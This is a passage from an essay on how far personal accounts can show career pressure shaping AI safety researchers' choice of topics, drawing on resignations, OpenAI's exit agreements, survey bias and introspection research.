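His scientific interests were also pulling him away. He had always cared more about the software that decides what a robot does than about the hardware, and he liked reinforcement learning best. But robotics researchers were increasingly using imitation learning, where robots copy demonstrations, because it is easier to debug and shows results sooner. Language models were also starting to act in the world through software. He expected useful software agents to arrive before general-purpose robots and wanted to work on how they choose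 their actions.

He had considered safety research in the early 2010s, when he enjoyed its mathematics but doubted that any of it would matter. By 2024 the field had plenty of practical work that suited his skills. He had also worked through whether AI would develop dangerous goals and succeed in pursuing them, and put the chance of disaster at around 2%, which he thought was high enough to deserve attention. Still, he said he wasn't calculating his expected impact, and that getting agents to choose good actions was "just a problem I'm really interested in".

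Irpan doesn't deny that career considerations played a part in his move to safety. Some counted against it. A colleague had argued that researchers do better by specialising, and Irpan would lose part of the advantage he had from eight years in robotics. Other considerations favoured the move. He expected software agents to become important, thought it best to switch early because expertise takes time to build, and looked forward to some practical benefits of not working with hardware. He was also able to change fields without leaving his company. By his own account, interest and a wish for change seem to have mattered most, but he probably wouldn't have moved if safety had remained as theoretical and unfashionable as it was in the early 2010s.

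Irpan knew the case against company safety work two years before Ngo's essay appeared. He mentions that safety-motivated people produced scaling laws, and that RLHF led to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Some critics conclude from this that researchers use the language of safety to hide an interest in money. Irpan replies that anyone can call anyone else insincere or confused, that the accused can't disprove it on the spot, and that people can only judge by what the person does afterwards. He thinks most of the people he talks to about safety are either genuine or confused, and he would rather they aim for safety while confused than not aim for it at all.

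Ngo agrees that actions are better evidence than words, but Irpan gives colleagues the benefit of the doubt until their behaviour counts against them. Ngo wants to see people act against their own interests, such as by criticising their employer, before he trusts their judgement about complicated trade-offs. Neither approach can show why someone chose a topic, because a researcher may criticise the company while studying whatever is fashionable, or keep quiet while working on an unpopular problem.

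### What people say when they resign

Public resignations look like a promising source because people who have left a company no longer need to please it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes the statements of two safety-minded researchers who resigned within days of each other in February 2026.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter about several connected crises in the world, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry and become "invisible". The pressures he meant could have been on the choice of research topics, his values, his time or the company's decisions. Tech Brew's description of the letter does not connect them to any project he took up or dropped for his career.

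Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the *New York Times* because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI to Facebook and said that users had trusted the chatbot with very private thoughts. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence answers, but Hitzig feared that it was building a business with strong incentives to break its own rules. As Tech Brew reports it, her complaint is about how commercial pressure may change a company's conduct, not how it changed her research.

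Statements like these show that some researchers will give up a job at a leading AI company over a disagreement. They are weak evidence about pressure on research choices, because a person can object to advertisements after years of choosing their work freely. Ngo says that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and he suspects that employees got used to the change gradually. They may also have agreed with it, or thought they could do more good by staying.

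A company can also change what people study by dissolving their team, regardless of anyone's ambition. In the same week as the two resignations, the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, set up in 2024 to help keep AGI development true to the company's founding mission. According to Tech Brew, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was "wrapping up" and that he would become the company's "chief futurist". When Brundage's team broke up, Ngo left OpenAI because staying would have meant much less freedom. A colleague who stayed and moved to another topic might have had no career motive beyond keeping the job.

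## Who gives an account and who stays silent

A researcher's account of career pressure can serve as evidence only if someone asks for it or something prompts the researcher to write it. The researcher must also be free to speak and willing to do so, and other people must notice the account. Some researchers drop out at each of these steps. If those who have felt career pressure drop out at a different rate from the rest, the remaining accounts will give a false impression of how common it is.

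### How silence distorts the count

Let p be the true share of researchers whose choices career pressure has affected, here called "pressured" for short. A fraction a of them say so publicly. Among the other researchers, a fraction b say publicly that career pressure played no part. The share of speakers who report pressure is then:

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The numerator covers the pressured people who speak, and the denominator covers everyone who speaks. If a and b are equal, the result is p, however few people speak, so the distortion comes from the difference between the two rates.

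Suppose that 20% of a field of 1,000 researchers are pressured. If 60% of them speak and 20% of the others do, the public hears from 120 pressured researchers and 160 others, so 43% of those who speak are pressured. If only 10% of the pressured researchers speak and 30% of the others do, the public hears from 20 and 240, and the share is 8%. A reader would conclude that nearly half the field was pressured in the first case and hardly anyone in the second.

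Only the ratio of a to b matters. A filter that halves the pressured group's chance of being heard could cancel out one that doubles it, so we can't tell from one bias whether the total is too high or too low.

Essays are harder to interpret than survey answers because few people write one to say that their career had no effect on their research. Adam Gleave came close, but he was replying to someone else's complaint. If unpressured researchers almost never write, nearly all the accounts will report pressure, whatever share of researchers felt it. Counting the accounts that report pressure reveals little about that share. Among 1,000 researchers, we would expect ten such accounts if 50 were pressured and 20% of them wrote about it, or if 500 were pressured and 2% of them did. To choose between these cases, we would need to know how likely pressured researchers are to write about it, and the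 surveys and essays give no estimate of that.

### Being asked or moved to write

Surveys mostly reach people who are still in the field. Bo and colleagues recruited largely at a conference, and AE Studio through LessWrong, so researchers who have left the profession are easy to miss. Some of them may have left because nobody would fund or publish the topic they cared about, and missing their answers makes career pressure look rarer than it is. Others, like the student who quit a PhD in Germany, left for different reasons. Missing their answers has the opposite effect, though probably a smaller one if career pressure makes people more likely to leave.

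LessWrong users tend to respect people who admit mistakes in public, so a confession can improve the writer's standing there. This probably encourages people who have felt career pressure to write about it, but it favours accounts that offer a lesson. Alex Turner, for example, could describe his concern with upvotes as a habit he had outgrown. Someone who chose a topic for the salary and is still happy with the decision has no such lesson to offer and less reason to write.

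The same culture may also encourage people to confess too much. One reader thought Turner had mistaken ordinary stages of learning for faults. If some writers blame career pressure for choices they would have made anyway, some confessions will come from people outside the pressured group, an error the formula doesn't account for.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can prevent people from speaking. In May 2024, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. Its non-disparagement clause barred them from ever criticising the company, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay. For many, this was probably worth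 millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign an agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

OpenAI told Piper it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Sam Altman then acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about this and should have. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former staff promising not to cancel their equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was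 mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

Outsiders could not easily tell how many former OpenAI employees had been released from their non-disparagement clauses. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. The post invited former employees who were free of the clause to say so, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. The idea came from "warrant canaries", which are companies' statements that they have never received a secret government demand for data. A company that later receives one can remove its statement without breaking the secrecy order.

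The five reports were ambiguous in the same way as the ten confessions. OpenAI might have released few people, or it might have released nearly everyone and about 1% mentioned it. Piper argued in the comments that the release was wide. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees since before it happened, and all of them later told her OpenAI had released them. She had also heard from many others, and thought anyone left out would probably have contacted her. People who signed before 2019 did not always receive an email, but those she knew of could get released by asking.

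One early employee said they stayed silent even after an email lifted the ban on criticism, because it hadn't lifted the ban on mentioning the agreement. They waited until the company gave permission to discuss it.

Piper's evidence is better than a count of public statements because she could follow up with people she had already spoken to, whether or not they wanted to announce anything. Someone studying career pressure could similarly list researchers in advance and approach all of them, including those who have left the field.

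The clause would have suppressed accounts that blamed the employer more than accounts in which people blamed themselves, so pressure from the employer would have looked rarer than it was. A former employee could probably have said "I chose this topic for the salary" without criticising OpenAI. Saying that a manager had discouraged research that might embarrass the company would have been much riskier.

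It may not have been the main reason for silence, however. A former OpenAI employee with ties to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, had signed the agreement but could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting a decision. This person thought three other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies:

- confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw inside the company;
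- informal retaliation, such as less enthusiasm for joint research or trouble for the critic's former colleagues;
- researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements with staff. The policy gives employees an anonymous line for raising concerns, but OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. A researcher who dropped a project for career reasons may therefore be unable to say what the project was.

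### Choosing to disclose

People who are still employed or looking for work have the most to lose by disclosing career pressure. A student who needs a reference has reason not to describe an adviser's demands, and a grantee who admits to shaping a proposal around a funder's tastes may put the next grant at risk. Turner wrote about his PhD as he was finishing it, and Richard Ngo wrote about OpenAI after he left. Sam Marks, who discussed his own motives while working at Anthropic, is an exception. Such silence makes career pressure look rarer than it is, and can also make it look like a thing of the past.

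A dispute at OpenAI may have added to the fear. In autumn 2026 the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety teams. They said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire people for raising concerns (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

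The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

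Outsiders cannot tell from these reports who is right. OpenAI's remaining staff could become more cautious even if the company had good grounds for the firings, because they may not know which contacts with outsiders are safe. So far the evidence of a chilling effect comes from the people OpenAI fired. KJZZ quotes no current employee who has gone quiet, though such a person would be unlikely to talk to a reporter.

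Whistleblower laws offer little protection to researchers who describe career pressure, because they mainly cover reports of crimes or dangers. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They prefer a federal bill that would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Congress had not passed it by November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even under that bill, a researcher who complained that promotions favour publishable topics would have trouble showing a specific danger.

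### Concealment and confabulation

A researcher may fail to report career pressure because they believe a mistaken explanation of their own behaviour (confabulation) or because they know their motive and withhold it (concealment).

A hypothetical mathematics graduate who went into interpretability for the jobs could tell a hiring panel that she had always thought it the most important problem. She is concealing her motive if she remembers looking through the job advertisements first, and confabulating if she has come to believe her own account, but the panel can't tell which from her words.

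A promise of secrecy may change what a researcher says if they are concealing a motive, because they have weighed the consequences of admitting it. It won't change the answer of someone who believes their own explanation. If researchers admit to more career pressure in anonymous surveys than in signed ones, some of them were probably concealing it. If the answers are the same, the researchers may all be describing their motives correctly, or some may be sincerely mistaken.

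### Being noticed

Accounts that get more attention have more effect on what people believe about the field. Jan Kulveit complained that former company staff get more attention than people who refused to join, and recent news coverage fits his complaint. KJZZ reports that lawmakers and others outside the field took notice when an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about AI. A doctoral student who drops a theoretical project because reviewers dislike it will not normally make the news.

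Reporters are interested in conflict between a researcher and a powerful company, so press coverage probably exaggerates career pressure at AI companies relative to universities and small research groups. It may also obscure what the pressure consists of, because many accounts of choosing a topic are about duller matters, such as which papers are quick to write. People who joined a company, liked the work and stayed also get little attention, so the effect on the total amount of pressure reported is uncertain.

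### How surveyors reduce concealment

People also hide drug use, prejudice and illegal payments, so survey researchers have studied concealment for decades. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a sensitive question distorts people's answers only if four conditions all hold. Respondents must have an audience in mind, believe this audience could work out their answer, have an idea of which answer it prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. The audience could be an employer, a spouse or the respondents themselves.

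A company researcher has no reason to fear her manager if she believes that nobody can trace her answers to an anonymous survey. But alignment research is a small field, and a few details about someone's job and topic may identify them. A careful surveyor would collect few such details and publish results only for large groups.

Another idea raised in the discussion of OpenAI's agreements was for AI companies to highlight some of their public statements and let employees add anonymous objections beside them. The proposal was mainly about safety commitments, but a company could also highlight a claim that its safety researchers choose their own topics.

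The list experiment offers stronger protection, because even the surveyor doesn't learn an individual's answer. Respondents see several statements and report only how many apply to them. Suppose a surveyor randomly divides alignment researchers into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers for a conference" and "I have worked in more than one country". The second group sees the same four and a sensitive one, "I chose my current topic mainly to help my career".

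If the first group reports an average of 1.9 statements and the second an average of 2.2, the sensitive statement applies to an estimated 30% of researchers. Because researchers are assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should average about 1.9 in both, and the extra 0.3 comes from the fifth, sensitive statement. Each person it applies to adds one to the count, so an average increase of 0.3 corresponds to 30% of people.

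The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one applies to them. Surveyors therefore try to mix common statements with rare ones. The method also depends on respondents counting truthfully and treating the other statements the same way when the sensitive one is added.

Blair and colleagues describe a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections that used both list experiments and direct questions. The two methods gave similar results on whether people had received money from a politician or party, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for whether the money had influenced their vote. Respondents seem to have been willing to admit receiving the money but less willing to admit that it influenced them. Safety researchers might likewise readily agree that career incentives exist while hiding that they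 responded to them.

The main drawback is that the method needs many respondents. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the harmless ones add random variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with typical lists, the estimate has about 14 times the variance of one from a direct question, so a surveyor would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly.

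No survey of alignment researchers could come close to that. With about 125 respondents, as in the AE Studio survey, the same formula gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% would be compatible with a true figure almost anywhere from zero to about 60%. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, roughly halves the variance, but the range would still be very wide.

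Direct questions may be a better choice than list experiments, even if some people lie. Blair and colleagues compared the two methods across 30 years of studies and found that the bias in direct answers was typically below 10 percentage points. By their formula, in a sample of 125, a list experiment is more accurate only if the direct question is off by more than about 16 points. The studies they compared were mostly about politics and private behaviour, so the bias could be larger among researchers who fear that a small community will recognise them.

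A larger sample would not solve the problem of confabulation. Blair and colleagues point out that a list experiment hides answers from other people but not from the respondents themselves, so it can't correct for what respondents won't admit to themselves. They also doubt that people can accurately report unconscious attitudes. If the mathematics graduate believes she chose interpretability for its importance, she will leave the career statement out of her count, just as she would answer no to a direct question.

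## Why a sincere account of one's own motives can be wrong

An investigator has to know the real cause of a choice to catch an honest mistake about the motive, and nobody knows the real cause of a safety researcher's choice of topic. Psychologists have mostly studied much smaller choices, where they can control a cause themselves and then ask people for their reasons.

### Reasons that were not the cause

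*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several experiments of this kind. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

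In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to say "Tide" when the experimenter told them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

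When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But their answers did not match the pairs' actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have affected. A direct question can therefore produce false admissions as well as true ones, which matters for any survey that asks researchers whether they have felt career pressure.

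People also named causes that had no apparent effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved they were, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

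Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, using common-sense theories they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application for a crisis counsellor post. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had affected each rating.

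On intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). On the other three ratings the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so the reports were practically useless. A separate group, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's opinion. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports and were just as accurate on intelligence (0.98), which suggests that the readers knew no more about their own reasoning than a stranger could guess.

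### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish, and that some people may have been right that another cause mattered more than the one the experimenters had arranged. They also acknowledged deliberately picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

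The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that people had some access to their own reasons. The correlations above compare group averages, which can hide individuals who knew quite well what had swayed them. Smith and Miller thought it would be more useful to ask under what conditions people can report their reasons than whether they can at all.

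Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied problem-solving, argued influentially that people are fairly reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task or immediately afterwards. They are less reliable about events long past. They are also less reliable when asked why they did something, because they may have to work out an answer. On this view, a doctoral student who writes "reviewers will hate this, so I'll use the benchmark" in her notes is recording a thought. If someone asks her five years later why she left theoretical work, she may have to construct an explanation.

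### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment showed that people in general were wrong, but not which individuals were. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify those individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

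People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these rounds. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the substituted face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Vividness and confidence are therefore not reasons to place more trust in a person's account of a motive.

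Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. The same team got a similar result with 80 more people in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). A later paper, *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, summarises the research as showing that many people miss such swaps even when experimenters take account of attention, engagement with the task and social effects.

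The experiments show how easily people can produce reasons for an outcome once they believe they chose it. A safety researcher who joined a project because it was the only one with a vacancy might later explain, sincerely, why she had picked it over the others. The experiments do not rule out that people had good reasons for their original choices. A few participants described the face they had really chosen, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

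### When people do know how they chose

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students but added an interview of 17 to 45 minutes after one of the three swapped choices. The student got the swapped photograph face down, and the interviewer helped them relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what had happened, such as which face the student had looked at first and what they had noticed next, but never asked "why".

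After these interviews, students detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% when the experimenter simply asked for their reasons. There were only about 25 guided interviews, and the interviewer knew the photograph was a substitute. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that a separate interviewer would have changed the trick, and they checked the transcripts to make sure the interviewer had not described the original face. An interviewer who hoped the student would notice could still have influenced the result through tone or persistence.

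Detecting a swap also requires less self-knowledge than identifying a motive. Students who had spent half an hour remembering a face were well placed to notice that they were holding a different one, whether or not they knew what had attracted them to the original. The more useful lesson for anyone interviewing safety researchers is probably to ask a researcher about the week in which she changed topic, including whom she spoke to and what she read, rather than only why she changed. Other people can check those details, whereas her explanation may only be a theory about herself.

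*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for self-knowledge. In each of three studies, about 300 Americans each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the feature weights that best explained each person's choices.

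The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The home figures might overstate participants' accuracy, since about half of them relied on a single feature and only had to name it. But without those people, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about the mental shortcuts they had used, such as looking only at the feature they cared about most.

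Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to observers and paid the observers for accurate guesses about that person's reasons. The participants' own reports were still more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that a report counts as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, and people's reports met that standard, at least for choices like these.

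A safety researcher explaining a choice of topic has a harder task than the participants in Morris and colleagues' study. The study listed every relevant feature for the participants and asked about them straight after the choices. The participants also had little reason to be embarrassed about caring more about a kitchen than a garden. A researcher who has changed topic has to work out which of an unlimited number of features mattered, often years later, and may not like the answer.

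### Two opposite mistakes

People can be wrong about a career motive by denying one that influenced them or claiming one that did not. A survey of doctors shows how difficult it can be to tell these mistakes apart. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, asked trainee doctors about gifts and other promotions from drug companies, and 105 of 117 replied. Of these, 61% said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were similarly unaffected. Every trainee who considered free pens or conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them.

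The trainees all worked in four San Francisco hospitals, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2001), so they may have had one another in mind when asked about other physicians. If so, many of them were either underestimating the effect of promotions on themselves or overestimating it on colleagues. Steinman and colleagues did not measure what anyone prescribed, so the trainees may have been right about themselves and too cynical about everyone else, although people often cite the survey as evidence of self-deception.

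#### Denying a motive that mattered

The psychologist Ziva Kunda explained in 1990 how people can reach a conclusion they want without feeling that they have cheated. They can believe it only if they can make a case for it that would seem reasonable to an impartial person. But their wish to believe it affects which memories, arguments and standards of proof they use to make that case, and they don't notice this influence.

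This process can happen easily in safety research because almost any topic has some respectable argument for it. Suppose the hypothetical mathematics graduate would like a job at a well-known company. She might read the case for interpretability hoping to be persuaded and the case for her theoretical question looking for flaws. She could then honestly report that real arguments had convinced her. To tell how the job had affected her choice, she would need to know how she would have read the same arguments if the theoretical work had paid more.

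Two other tendencies that Nisbett and Wilson describe could lead researchers to overlook career pressure. People seldom cite things that didn't happen as causes. A student may drop an idea because her adviser never showed interest in it, but since nobody criticised it, she has no incident to remember. People also tend to look for causes as large as their effects. Nisbett recalls that insomniacs he and a colleague interviewed blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated room or irregular hours. A researcher explaining ten years in a field may similarly cite her concern about human extinction and forget that she started partly because someone had a spare desk.

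#### Claiming a motive that did not matter

People can also attribute too much to self-interest because it is such a familiar explanation. In studies that Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published in 1998, people overestimated how strongly self-interest affects behaviour. For example, they expected payment to affect others' willingness to give blood more than it did. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own choices with the same theories they apply to others. If so, some will accuse themselves of a career motive because they think people generally act on such motives.

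Part of Richard Ngo's essay on alignment research, *What just happened?*, relies on a similar assumption about outsiders. He writes that readers should interpret almost every capabilities researcher as mainly steered by "local incentives and power gradients". He thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more seriously than any comparable group. This could be true, since people who worry about catastrophe may well choose their work differently. But many capabilities researchers would presumably say they work on AI because it is interesting or will help people, and Ngo offers no evidence in the essay that their accounts are less accurate than his own colleagues'.

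Another reason for caution comes from the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued in 1940 that stated motives are answers people give when someone questions their conduct, and that each group has its own vocabulary of acceptable answers. An answer that settles the matter in one setting may sound evasive or naive in another. If an AI company's recruiter asks a researcher why she changed topic, she may talk about reducing risk. On a forum where people constantly discuss status and rationalisation, she may say she was chasing status. She could be sincere both times, because her decision had several causes and each audience drew her attention to a different one.

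People tend to believe confessions more readily than denials because a confession usually harms the speaker. That is a good reason to doubt that the speaker is lying, but the speaker may still be honestly mistaken. A confession can also be comforting. A researcher who blames careerism for five unproductive years avoids facing the possibility that she worked on the right problem and wasn't good enough to solve it.

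### Grading the accounts

These findings suggest four questions to ask about any account of career pressure:

| Question | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|
| When did the person write it? | While making the choice | Years later |
| What does it explain? | One particular decision | A general tendency |
| What supports it? | Emails, drafts or a costly act | Memory alone |
| Whose motive is it about? | The writer's own | Someone else's |

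People's accounts of their motives become less reliable with time because they forget what was influencing them. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, since people fill the gaps with whatever usually causes such behaviour. Even an early record can be incomplete. A student might tell her adviser in an email that a topic is important and tell a friend the same day that it will get her a job. It would be better to have both messages than only one.

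An account of one decision gives other people something to check, such as who else was there or what the alternatives were. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Alex Turner recommends separating observations from inferences, although he was not writing about how to read confessions. He gives "I often feel 'curiosity'" as an observation and "people are innately curious" as an inference. Similarly, "I checked my upvotes every morning" would be an observation, while "I chose my topic for the upvotes" would be an inference about cause, even though both are in the first person. Turner also asks people for examples of things that really happened, because he thinks that someone who can't give one may not have a clear idea of what they mean.

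Emails and drafts can confirm what a person was considering at the time. A person's choices can show what they were prepared to give up, as when Turner risked his funding to change advisers, but choices rarely show which of several motives was decisive. A researcher may turn down a large salary out of concern for safety, out of boredom, or because her friends would disapprove if she accepted.

People usually know more about their own choices than others do. Even Nisbett and Wilson, who doubted that people can observe their own reasoning, accepted that people know things about themselves that observers don't, including their intentions and what they were paying attention to. An observer may occasionally do better, but only if they saw something specific, such as a colleague losing interest in a topic the week a job offer arrived. A general impression that people in the field are careerist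 adds little, because it may be the same common-sense theory that the researchers apply to themselves.

The answers to these questions can't be added up into a score, because one weakness can make the other strengths irrelevant. For example, an email about why a colleague took a job may be dated and detailed, but its writer is still describing someone else's motive.

### One statement each from Turner and Ngo

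Turner writes that, "as far as I remember", he decided to begin his alignment work by becoming respected. He hedges the claim sensibly, and people are comparatively well placed to know their own intentions. But he wrote this about four years after he began the work, and he cites no message or diary entry from the time. A wish for respect is also general and could have affected many of his decisions or very few.

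Turner's essay gives another reason for caution. He says he used to see his life as a story, with himself as an "upstart alignment researcher", until a hand injury stopped him typing and spoiled it. An essay about mistakes and recovery is also a story, and a wish for respect is a natural start for one. His statement is reasonable evidence that he wanted respect, but much weaker evidence that this wish decided what he studied. Old messages in which he compared possible topics would help a good deal in judging whether it did.

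Ngo's account of his downvote does better on two of the questions, because it concerns a single act of his own and the forum recorded it. But he introduces his explanation, that he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, with "I think because". He had apparently forgotten the vote until he came across it again, so he may have inferred his motive from the vote, much as an outsider would.

Ngo might have thought the post was badly argued, whether or not he was also afraid. His other votes from that period could help settle this. If he downvoted several criticisms of AI companies but not equally weak posts on other subjects, his explanation would be more plausible.

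### How far the experiments carry over

Choosing a research programme can take months, whereas choosing a pair of stockings takes seconds. Some of the differences between these decisions should make researchers more accurate than shoppers about their reasons. Researchers discuss the decision with friends, write applications and compare alternatives, which gives them more to remember. The photograph experiments offer weak evidence for this. Johansson and colleagues found that people noticed more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, and Petitmengin and colleagues found that students had, on average, deliberated longer before the choices where they later spotted the swap. But these differences were only a few seconds, too little to extrapolate to a year of doctoral study.

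The stockings were also identical, so shoppers who explained their choice by quality had to be wrong. Research topics do differ in importance, difficulty and interest, so a researcher who says she chose a topic because it mattered may be correct.

Career pressure is also easier to notice than the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, and most people know that salaries and publications can influence them. By Nisbett and Wilson's reasoning, people should report a cause accurately when it is noticeable, it is plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. Career pressure usually meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because curiosity, skill and concern about risk are also plausible explanations.

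Other differences make researchers' accounts less trustworthy. Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their tasks so that people's self-esteem would not be at stake, but a researcher's view of why she does her work may be central to how she sees herself. A research direction also tends to emerge from many small steps, such as a course, a summer project and a conversation with an adviser, so she may have no single decision to remember.

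No one can repeat the experiments on real careers, because Morris and colleagues estimated what mattered to a person from 100 choices, and most researchers choose only a handful of major topics in their lives. In a more practical study, new doctoral students would write down every month which topics they were considering and what drew them to each. Investigators could ask for their reasons again five years later and compare the answers. The comparison would show how much the students' explanations had changed, though it could not reveal motives they had missed from the beginning.

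## What the accounts can and cannot show about drift

A researcher might correctly identify career pressure as her motive, in an account written at the time and supported by emails. Her account would still cover only one person, while a claim of drift is about how a whole field's mix of research changed, why it changed, and whether safety suffered as a result.

Personal accounts are most useful for explaining what causes drift. They show that career pressure does sometimes change research, and how. The researcher in AI for social impact who published fieldwork as a methods paper knew how much effort had gone into methods that weren't useful, and why, which nobody could have learned from the paper.

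The accounts can't show how often career pressure changes research choices, because we don't know how likely people with and without that pressure are to speak. They also can't show which way the pressure pushes on balance. Alex Turner risked his funding to move into safety, and Richard Ngo gave up money and prestige to do conceptual research. If 30 people leave theoretical work for better-paid jobs and all write essays about it, while 25 leave such jobs for theory, theory has still lost only five people.

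### Whether the mix of research changed

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 60 do theory and 40 run experiments on existing models. Over the next few years, 100 newcomers arrive, all of whom run experiments. Nobody leaves or changes topic, but the share doing theory falls from 60% to 30%.

Individual accounts would not reveal this change at all. If an interviewer asked all 200 researchers whether they had ever dropped a topic for the sake of their careers, all of them would honestly say no. The newcomers may not have felt any pressure when they chose a topic. Someone who liked experiments, joined a training programme that taught experimental work and then got a job doing it never had a theoretical project to give up.

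The same fall could happen in a field that doesn't grow. If 30 of the 60 theorists switched to experiments, theory would again go from 60% to 30%, but 30 people would have a switch to report. A chart of topic shares would look the same in both cases, even though the field that didn't grow has lost half its theorists. The growing field still has all 60 and has gained 100 experimenters, so it may be producing more useful work than before, even if some of the newcomers would have done more good in theory.

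People can also leave at different rates. Suppose that each year 20% of the theorists and 5% of the experimenters lose their funding and quit, and nobody replaces them. After five years about 20 theorists and 31 experimenters remain, and theory's share has fallen to 39%. Again nobody has switched, and the people who could explain the change have left the field.

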